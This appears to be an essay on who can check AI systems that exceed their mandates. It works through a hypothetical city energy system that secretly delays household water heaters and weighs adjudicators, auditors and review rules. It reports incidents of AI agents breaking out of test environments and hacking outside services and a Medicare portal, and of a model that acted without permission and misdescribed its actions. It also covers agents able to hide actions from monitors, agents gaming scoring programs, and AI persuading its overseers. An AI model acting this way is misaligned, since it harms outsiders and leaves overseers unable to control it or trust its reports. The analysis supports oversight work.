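The council can withdraw the system's authority at any time, and its staff could find the evening signals in the logs. But it has little reason to look, because lower bills help councillors win re-election and the council loses nothing unless something goes wrong. Most of what it knows probably comes from a monthly summary, which the system may write. If the council found out, it could vote openly to add appliances to the mandate, and the 2,000 households could then argue against the change. It could also say nothing, let the savings continue and blame the system if somebody fell ill.

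The 2,000 households lose, but they may not know why, since they could blame a cold shower on a faulty heater. If one in twenty traces the problem to the system, the council will receive 100 complaints from a city of 50,000 households. All 2,000 households can vote against the councillors, but they are only 4 per cent of the city's households, and other voters like the savings.

The council could also buy them off. Paying each of them $60 a month would still leave $180,000 of the savings, and nobody would have a reason to complain. The system would still be doing something nobody had authorised, and it might later use the same signals for a purpose people liked less.

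The supplier, which built and maintains the system, is best placed to notice the practice because its engineers understand the logs. Suppose its contract pays it a tenth of the savings, or $30,000 a month, and exposure would cost it $2 million in lost business. If it cares only about money, it will stop the practice only if it thinks the chance of exposure in any month is above 1.5 per cent. A fixed fee would remove this temptation, though the supplier might still want to advertise the savings to other cities.

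The power stations that sell electricity to the city might alert the council instead, since they lose evening sales and can see the city buying less. But they have no say in the mandate, and the council could dismiss their complaint as self-interested.

On these assumptions, the overseers would probably stop the practice if it caused a scandal and tolerate it if it worked well. Overseers with different contracts or stronger principles might behave better, so we should look at what real overseers have done.

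### OpenAI's pauses

Overseers have some large advantages over the states and the courts. A state cannot take a power away from Congress, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban on guns near schools five years after Congress passed it. The council, by contrast, could disconnect the water heaters in an afternoon.

OpenAI demonstrated this speed several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which it published that July, describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and tried out internally. The model took unwanted actions of kinds that OpenAI's tests had not caught, so the company paused access and built new tests.

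In a more serious incident that same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company also halted reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date as 28 August.

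Astra was a forthcoming model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, the morning after the company concluded that it could not rule out that this skill was at a "critical" level. OpenAI then delayed parts of Astra's development.

OpenAI also set up automated monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. When the monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. No court could respond that quickly, and few outsiders would know what to look for.

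OpenAI wrote that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitors. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

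The pauses are good evidence that an overseer will sometimes give up something valuable to regain control of its systems, but weaker evidence that it would do so when exceeding the mandate is profitable. The August pause came after a break-in at other companies had already harmed outsiders and embarrassed OpenAI. OpenAI also kept working on customer products and some research during the pause.

In each case, OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. It promised in September to slow or stop "whenever we find" that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, so the company makes that finding. Powell made the same complaint about Congress after *Garcia*. OpenAI also doesn't always know its own systems as well as one might expect. In October, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that outside reviewers had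 found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors.

### A model that did too much

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, is a better test, because the model's overreach came with a benefit. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, the model also inaccurately described what it had done.

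According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks and was less likely than earlier models to stop before a job was done. But it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission and used outside tools even where that could be unsafe. As with the city's system, the persistence that made the model more useful also led it to exceed its limits. OpenAI shelved the release despite the model's usefulness, which counts against the suspicion that overseers always tolerate overreach when it is profitable.

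The people at risk in this case included OpenAI's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Jain said the company keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Customers resemble the states in Wechsler's account, because the company needs their continued support. A stranger whose website an agent breaks into has no such influence, so this decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that endangered only strangers.

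The episode also shows how quickly an overseer's knowledge can go out of date. In September OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model. In tests where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56 per cent of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Within a month the company was shelving Astra's successor because it strayed beyond its instructions. An overseer therefore has to check each new version, and it has a commercial reason to finish the checks quickly.

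### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competition can weaken an overseer's restraint even when nobody doubts its intentions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In February 2026 it revised its policy, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

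There is a reasonable case for the change, because if one careful company stops alone, its customers may go to less careful rivals and the public may be no safer. The companies are then like the states of East and West in the earlier example, each of which would resist only if it expected the other to. By late September the chief executives of both companies had called for slower development, which suggests that neither wanted to slow down alone.

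But the revision also shows the weakness of a limit that an overseer sets for itself. Anthropic could rewrite its pledge on its own, before it had given up much to honor it, whereas Congress cannot add to its written powers unless three-quarters of the states agree. The people the pledge was meant to protect had no vote on the change.

In August, a few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes this as a split between the two companies. Both may have been right about their own systems, but the public had to rely largely on each company's assessment of itself.

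### Australia's Medicare files

The Australian government did not know for almost three months that it had lost anything. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of messages that a minister released to parliament in November:

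| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
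| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. OpenAI's delay in reporting this is more troubling. It took 83 days to tell the agency, and it knew about the incident for at least 29 of those days. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. He said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first but had learned to pass on even partial information.

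Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A complaint could not have exposed the breach, because the affected agency had not noticed it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government would investigate why its own systems had not detected it.

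The case for overseers looks stronger when it comes to finding breaches. OpenAI found the Australian breach by searching billions of past runs, which no outsider could have done. By October the search was costing it more than $500,000 a day, and it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. But the company began the search only after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and without that incident it might never have looked for the Australian breach.

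Officials at the breached agency had mixed motives too. The security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides consented. He may have wanted time to fix the portal and prepare an accurate statement. But an agency that has failed to notice an intruder also has reasons to keep quiet, and the agreement would have left no one to tell the public.

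Australia cannot dismiss OpenAI's managers or narrow an agent's instructions, but it can legislate. The government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents and an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome a reporting rule. Such a rule would help the losers find out about incidents, but only those the company had detected.

### Whether a system can talk its overseers round

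An overseer who knows what the system did still has to judge whether it was within the mandate, and the system may take part in that discussion. In the city example, a councillor might ask why the water heaters start late, and the system might explain fluently how this counts as buying electricity.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive such systems can be, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers are from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

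AI systems moved opinions further than every group of people they faced. They beat randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

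In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at detecting false claims. Whether they thought a speaker had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that speaker's claims that were inaccurate.

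Among people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. But an overseer may talk to a system every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention human auditors as possible targets of persuasion but did not test any. Their participants were members of the public discussing politics with a system instructed to persuade them. An engineer who reviews an agent has logs to check and professional reasons to be suspicious, and does not have to take the agent's word. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about the councillor than about the engineer. Knowledge gave only modest protection in the experiments, though. The AI's lead over human persuaders was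 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

It also complicates Caputo's suggestion that AI systems should have to give reasons. Reasons help an overseer only if they are true, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not always describe its actions accurately. Engineers can compare a model's stated reasons with the reasoning it writes while it works. But The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI scientist, has said this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives.

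A simpler precaution follows from the experiment on length and speed. The council could require a one-page monthly report and take a week to consider it, which might remove much of the system's advantage in argument. But the page limit would also make it easier for the system to leave out the water heaters.

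## What would an independent adjudicator of an AI mandate need, and would it work?

A family whose water heater starts late every evening needs to be able to complain to someone other than the council that benefits from the delay. An independent adjudicator would decide only whether the mandate allowed the system to control the heater. An ordinary court might take the case, but few people would hire a lawyer over a burden they value at $60 a month. A cheaper tribunal, or a panel of lawyers and engineers, could decide the case instead.

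Katyal has proposed a similar layer of review for automated decisions, mainly to protect minorities from unequal treatment. An adjudicator of mandates has the narrower task of deciding whether a system did only what it was authorised to do. This is a separate question from fairness, because a mandate may require unfair treatment, and a system can exceed its mandate while treating everyone alike.

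### The water heaters before an adjudicator

The adjudicator first needs someone who can bring a case. American federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered a legal injury, which is why the health insurance requirement survived its last challenge. That rule would work badly here, because few of the affected households know enough to sue. The adjudicator should therefore also hear employees of the council and the supplier, and it needs an inspector who can sample the logs and open a case when nobody has complained. The power stations that lose evening sales could also bring a case, since their selfish motive has no bearing on whether the system exceeded its mandate.

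The adjudicator must also decide whether the system has to stop while the case goes on. If it may continue, the council has an incentive to prolong the case, but if any complaint stops it, a power station can shut down a useful service by filing one. A complete halt would cost the city $300,000 a month in savings, to spare 2,000 households a burden they value at $120,000. Exempting only those households would cost about $12,000, if every home contributes equally to the savings. The adjudicator could get close to this by ordering the council to tell everyone what the system is doing and let anyone opt out until the ruling. Some people who hardly mind the delay would also opt out, so the cost would be higher than $12,000.

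The adjudicator should consider these sums only when deciding on the temporary order. The final ruling is about whether the system has authority over household appliances, and saving money doesn't add them to its list of tasks.

The adjudicator also needs evidence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes requiring American government agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on every AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. It would record the system's purpose, whether a person checks its output, its test results, who is responsible for it and how it has changed. A city could ask its supplier to keep the same record. The log of changes would help show when the evening signals began and who approved the update that caused them.

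Caputo would also require an agency to give notice when an update significantly changes a system's results, for instance by more than a preset threshold. A jump from a few repair days a month to every evening would surely count, so if an update caused it, households would have learned of the practice when it began.

A dossier describes the system in general, but this case depends on what the system did on particular evenings, and the supplier might have altered the logs. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) includes a safeguard in its design for an economy of AI agents with different owners. Each agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity record before anyone evaluates its work. If someone later alters the record, it no longer matches the fingerprint. A match proves only that the record hasn't changed since the fingerprint was made, and the record may have been false or incomplete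 from the start.

The supplier may also claim that its records are trade secrets. Caputo proposes a protective order, which lets the court and, where appropriate, the challengers' experts see the material without publishing it. If the supplier still refuses, the adjudicator should be free to assume that the missing records would have counted against it. Otherwise a supplier with something to hide would do best to keep no records.

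Caputo suggests that courts give "deference to audit". If an agency has kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system and had outsiders verify the work, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw. The adjudicator could sensibly treat the system's demand forecasts this way, since a lawyer is poorly placed to judge them. But an audit of accuracy can't show whether "buying electricity" includes switching off somebody's heater. The adjudicator should decide that for itself, much as the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges should no longer defer to federal agencies' interpretations of the law.

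In this example, the households have the better argument. The council mentioned appliances once, in connection with repairs, and would hardly have needed to if the power to buy electricity already covered them. The supplier could reply that a specific permission need not narrow a general one. Australia's High Court accepted similar reasoning in the Work Choices case, so the households might still lose.

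### The ruling and who enforces it

If the households win, the adjudicator has to choose a remedy. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision a flawed system has made could harm people the flaw never affected, and adds that courts can often order a narrower correction. Here the adjudicator could forbid the evening signals, leave the forecasting alone and order compensation for the affected households.

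The council could respond by voting openly to add evening control to the mandate. An adjudicator that only enforces the mandate's limits could not protect the households from that vote. The households would need a right, such as a medical exemption.

The adjudicator's independence depends on who appoints and pays its members. The council and a body that represents households might each choose half the members for a single long term, as Germany's two legislative chambers do for the Constitutional Court. A fixed levy on the electricity contract could fund the adjudicator, if neither the council nor the supplier could cut the levy after an unwelcome ruling.

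Two Supreme Court decisions, neither about city tribunals, create further problems for a national body in the United States. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President. A federal agency that ruled on AI mandates would therefore probably answer to the President, who may have his own reasons to favour a developer or a government department that uses its systems. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) had already moved some civil penalty cases from agencies to courts with juries, so a national adjudicator with the power to fine might have to be a court.

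Somebody must also carry out the ruling. A court can make a criminal law ineffective by refusing to convict, but it can't stop a water heater from responding to a signal. One solution would be to build heaters that accept only signals with a valid permission code, and to have a separate metering company control the codes. If the adjudicator ruled against evening control, the company would cancel the codes that allow it. Without something like this, the adjudicator would have to ask an ordinary court to enforce its orders, which would cause delay.

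### Outsiders inside the AI companies

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators have weaker terms, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

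OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months at the company and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

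The companies choose their own evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what the evaluators say. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

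Financial independence is another concern. Anthropic is paying Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to act as an evaluator, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Under Anthropic's criteria, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, an evaluator should not depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

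Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR can describe a breach in detail but Anthropic decides how to respond.

Employees would be important witnesses for an adjudicator, but they may be nervous about speaking. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an adjudicator would need a rule that protects people who bring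 it evidence.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives auditors a more formal role. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls "are operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board receives the results and makes sure that problems are fixed.

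The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Its signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Even then, an auditor would be checking whether controls work in general, so the electricity supplier could have excellent monitoring, pass its audit and still be wrong about what the mandate allows.

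Two California bills would regulate those who check AI systems. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment might make auditors more careful. But a certificate covers a model in general, and a household would still have nobody to ask about what a system did in a particular case.

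### AgentCity's panel of judges

AgentCity includes a body that can rule on particular acts. In Ruan and Zhang's design, AI agents vote on the rules for their joint work, software enforces those rules and humans act as judges. Everything of economic importance goes through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Automatic monitors freeze an agent that behaves unusually, and a panel of at least five people, preferably seven, then reviews the evidence. The panel can lift the freeze, penalise the agent's human owner or amend the system's constitution.

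Panel members can't judge cases that involve agents linked to them, and no member may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row. Each member also puts up a deposit. If the deposits of a seven-member panel add up to the value of the whole project, bribing five members would cost at least 71 per cent of that value, by Ruan and Zhang's formula. They conclude that bribery would make no economic sense.

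That conclusion assumes a bribed member is certain to lose the deposit. But confiscating a deposit takes a two-thirds vote, so if the panel itself votes, three corrupt members out of seven could protect one another by voting against it. The design adds a watchdog, and much would then depend on it. An outsider might also gain more from a corrupt ruling than the project is worth.

The panel's power to amend the constitution is a more basic weakness, because the body that judges the limits can also change them. Outsiders also have no obvious way to reach the panel. It learns of problems from the automatic monitors, from signs that agents are coordinating their votes and from its own members' reading of the records. None of these would reveal that a night worker has a cold shower. The experiment that Ruan and Zhang describe also can't show how well people would judge, because it replaces the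 human panel with software that follows fixed decision rules.

| Body | What it examines | Can it rule on a particular act? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No | A public report, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models might secretly work against their developer | No | Two public reports |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | No | A report to a committee of the board |
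| Courts under Caputo's proposal | Government decisions made with AI | Yes | An order to redo, correct or cancel a decision |
| AgentCity's panel | The conduct of agents in the system | Yes | A freeze, a penalty or a change to the rules |

### How much should a reviewer be able to overrule?

A body that can overrule a system can also replace good decisions with bad ones. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measures this risk for reviewers that are AI models. The preprint compares a reviewer that can replace any decision with one that must first prove the decision breaches a binding constraint.

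Ali used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and 96 invented policy problems. Each problem has seven imaginary people with different ideal policies, and seven policies to choose from. One person is protected, so the chosen policy must not be too far from that person's ideal. Among the policies that pass this test, the right answer is the one closest to everybody's wishes overall. Ali calls these spatial tasks because each policy has a position on a map of preferences.

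A second set of 96 tasks involved choosing a portfolio of public projects. The portfolio had to produce the greatest total benefit while staying within a budget and covering enough of a protected group.

The reviewer saw each task three times, once with a correct proposal, once with a proposal that broke the binding constraint, and once with a proposal that complied but was not the best available. Ali applied two rules to the same review. Under the broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation replaced the proposal whenever a program could read the answer. Under the narrow rule, it replaced the proposal only if the reviewer had correctly documented a breach and offered a compliant replacement. A program checked the reviewer's figures against the task. Since the reviews were identical, any difference in results came from how much authority the reviewer had.

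For each model, the broad rule spoiled 85 of the 96 correct proposals on the spatial tasks, and the narrow rule spoiled none. The table gives the share of tasks that ended with the best permitted answer under the narrow rule, minus the share under the broad rule, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Correct proposals | Proposals in breach | Compliant but not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
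| Spatial, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

The plus and minus signs in the first and last columns are expected, because a reviewer that may not touch a compliant proposal cannot spoil a correct one or improve a mediocre one. The experiment measures how large these effects are. The narrow rule missed a lot of improvement on portfolios, where Mistral turned most of the mediocre ones into the best one under the broad rule.

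Which rule does better overall depends on how often each type of proposal turns up. Ali's formula multiplies the share of each type by the effect for that type and adds the results:

Δ = π<sub>C</sub>δ<sub>C</sub> + π<sub>V</sub>δ<sub>V</sub> + π<sub>U</sub>δ<sub>U</sub>

Here π is a share and δ an effect, while C, V and U stand for correct proposals, violations and proposals that comply but are not the best. Suppose that 70 per cent of portfolio proposals are correct, 10 per cent are in breach and 20 per cent comply but are not the best:

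- **Qwen:** 0.7 × 59.4 + 0.1 × (−2.1) + 0.2 × (−51.0) ≈ 31 points
- **Mistral:** 0.7 × 40.6 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × (−87.5) ≈ 11 points

The narrow rule wins with both models. If instead only 30 per cent of proposals are correct and 60 per cent comply but are not the best, it loses by about 13 points with Qwen and 40 with Mistral. The second mixture may be closer to how weak models behave. When Ali let the models make their own proposals on the spatial tasks, Qwen got 8 of 96 right and Mistral got 4, and most of their other proposals complied but were not the best.

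Failing to improve a mediocre decision is only a minor fault in an adjudicator, though. The council answers to voters, so it should decide whether the city could lower bills in some better way. An adjudicator that replaced any decision it thought second-best would be a rival overseer. If we count only whether outcomes met the binding constraints, the narrow rule did better on portfolios with both models, by 28.5 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral when the three types of proposal were equally common.

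On 48 of the spatial tasks, Ali also gave the reviewer an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or refer the case to someone else. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. Neither model referred any cases, but perhaps none warranted referral, since every task included the figures needed to settle it.

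Models this small are far behind the ones companies now use for serious work, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a stronger model or a human panel. But with those reviewers too, skill is separate from authority, and somebody has to test a particular reviewer before giving it power, since two models with the same instructions and options made nearly opposite mistakes.

The tasks were also much more clear-cut than a real dispute. A program could check every breach from a table of numbers. It could check in the same way whether the city's system sent a signal to a heater when no repair was under way, but not whether delaying a heater is a form of buying electricity, which is what the council and the households disagree about.

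### Vague mandates, slow rulings and captured judges

One objection is that many mandates will be too vague to enforce. American administrative law offers two partial answers, which Caputo described in his earlier paper. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be explicit when it delegates a major question. An adjudicator could adopt the second rule and hold that a system has no power over equipment in people's homes unless the mandate plainly grants it. A council that wanted the power would then have to ask for it openly.

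Judges have also enforced rules about the form of an act more reliably than boundaries between subjects, and a council can write its mandate using rules about form. "Send no signal to an appliance unless a repair is open on that street" is easier to apply than "buy electricity". Such rules will sometimes forbid something useful that nobody foresaw, but this matters less than it would in a constitution because the council can change the mandate at its next meeting.

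The adjudicator's slowness is harder to deal with. An AI system can act thousands of times before a tribunal has read the first complaint, and OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to respond to some of their alarms. The adjudicator can leave emergencies to automatic stops and the overseers, and concentrate on practices that go on for months because they suit the people in charge, such as evening control of water heaters. After a single irreversible act, such as the theft of data, it could only order compensation or a penalty.

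Because the developer produces most of the evidence, it could mislead even an honest adjudicator. In the city's case, an adjudicator could check the supplier's logs against other sources, such as the heaters' meters and the power stations' sales figures. An AI company's internal systems may have no such second source, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. Embedded evaluators would be most useful to an adjudicator where that source is missing. METR's staff could establish what a model did, and a separate body could then decide whether the model had permission to do it. The evaluators' agreements would have to let them give that body their evidence, including material they may not publish.

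Few people understand AI systems well, and many of them have worked for an AI company or hope to. Fixed terms, independent funding and a ban on judging former employers would help keep an adjudicator independent, though strict rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Published reasons would let other experts notice a pattern of rulings that favour one side. A captured adjudicator could do more damage than having no adjudicator, because its approval would reassure people who might otherwise keep asking questions.

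An AI judge could avoid both delay and the shortage of experts, but one built on the same model as the system it reviews may share its mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of breaches. Adding a second reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the first's would reduce that to 1 per cent, while adding a copy that made the same errors would leave it at 10. Ali's experiment with the models' own proposals can't show how much a different model would have helped, because each model reviewed its own work. A judge from another developer would be an improvement, but models trained on similar material may still misread a mandate in the same way.

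An AI judge also gives the system it judges a fixed target. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that can read the program that scores them, and may therefore fit their work to its test cases instead of the task. The paper's own design hides the scoring program from the agent. An adjudicator would have to publish its rules and rulings so that people could follow them, but it could keep secret which logs it inspects.

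Putting a person in charge of the AI judge helps only if that person actually makes the decisions. Caputo suggests random checks on how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations and how quickly they approve them. An official who never overrules the system, or who approves cases faster than anyone could read them, is not reviewing them.

The council and the supplier might still refuse to set up a body that could rule against them. But Myerson argues that a leader who can safely break promises finds it hard to win supporters, and by the same logic, a supplier that accepts an outside judge may find it easier to persuade a cautious city to sign a contract. This incentive works only if the city cares about its mandate. A council that mainly wants lower bills may prefer a supplier with no judge, in which case a state legislature would have to impose one.
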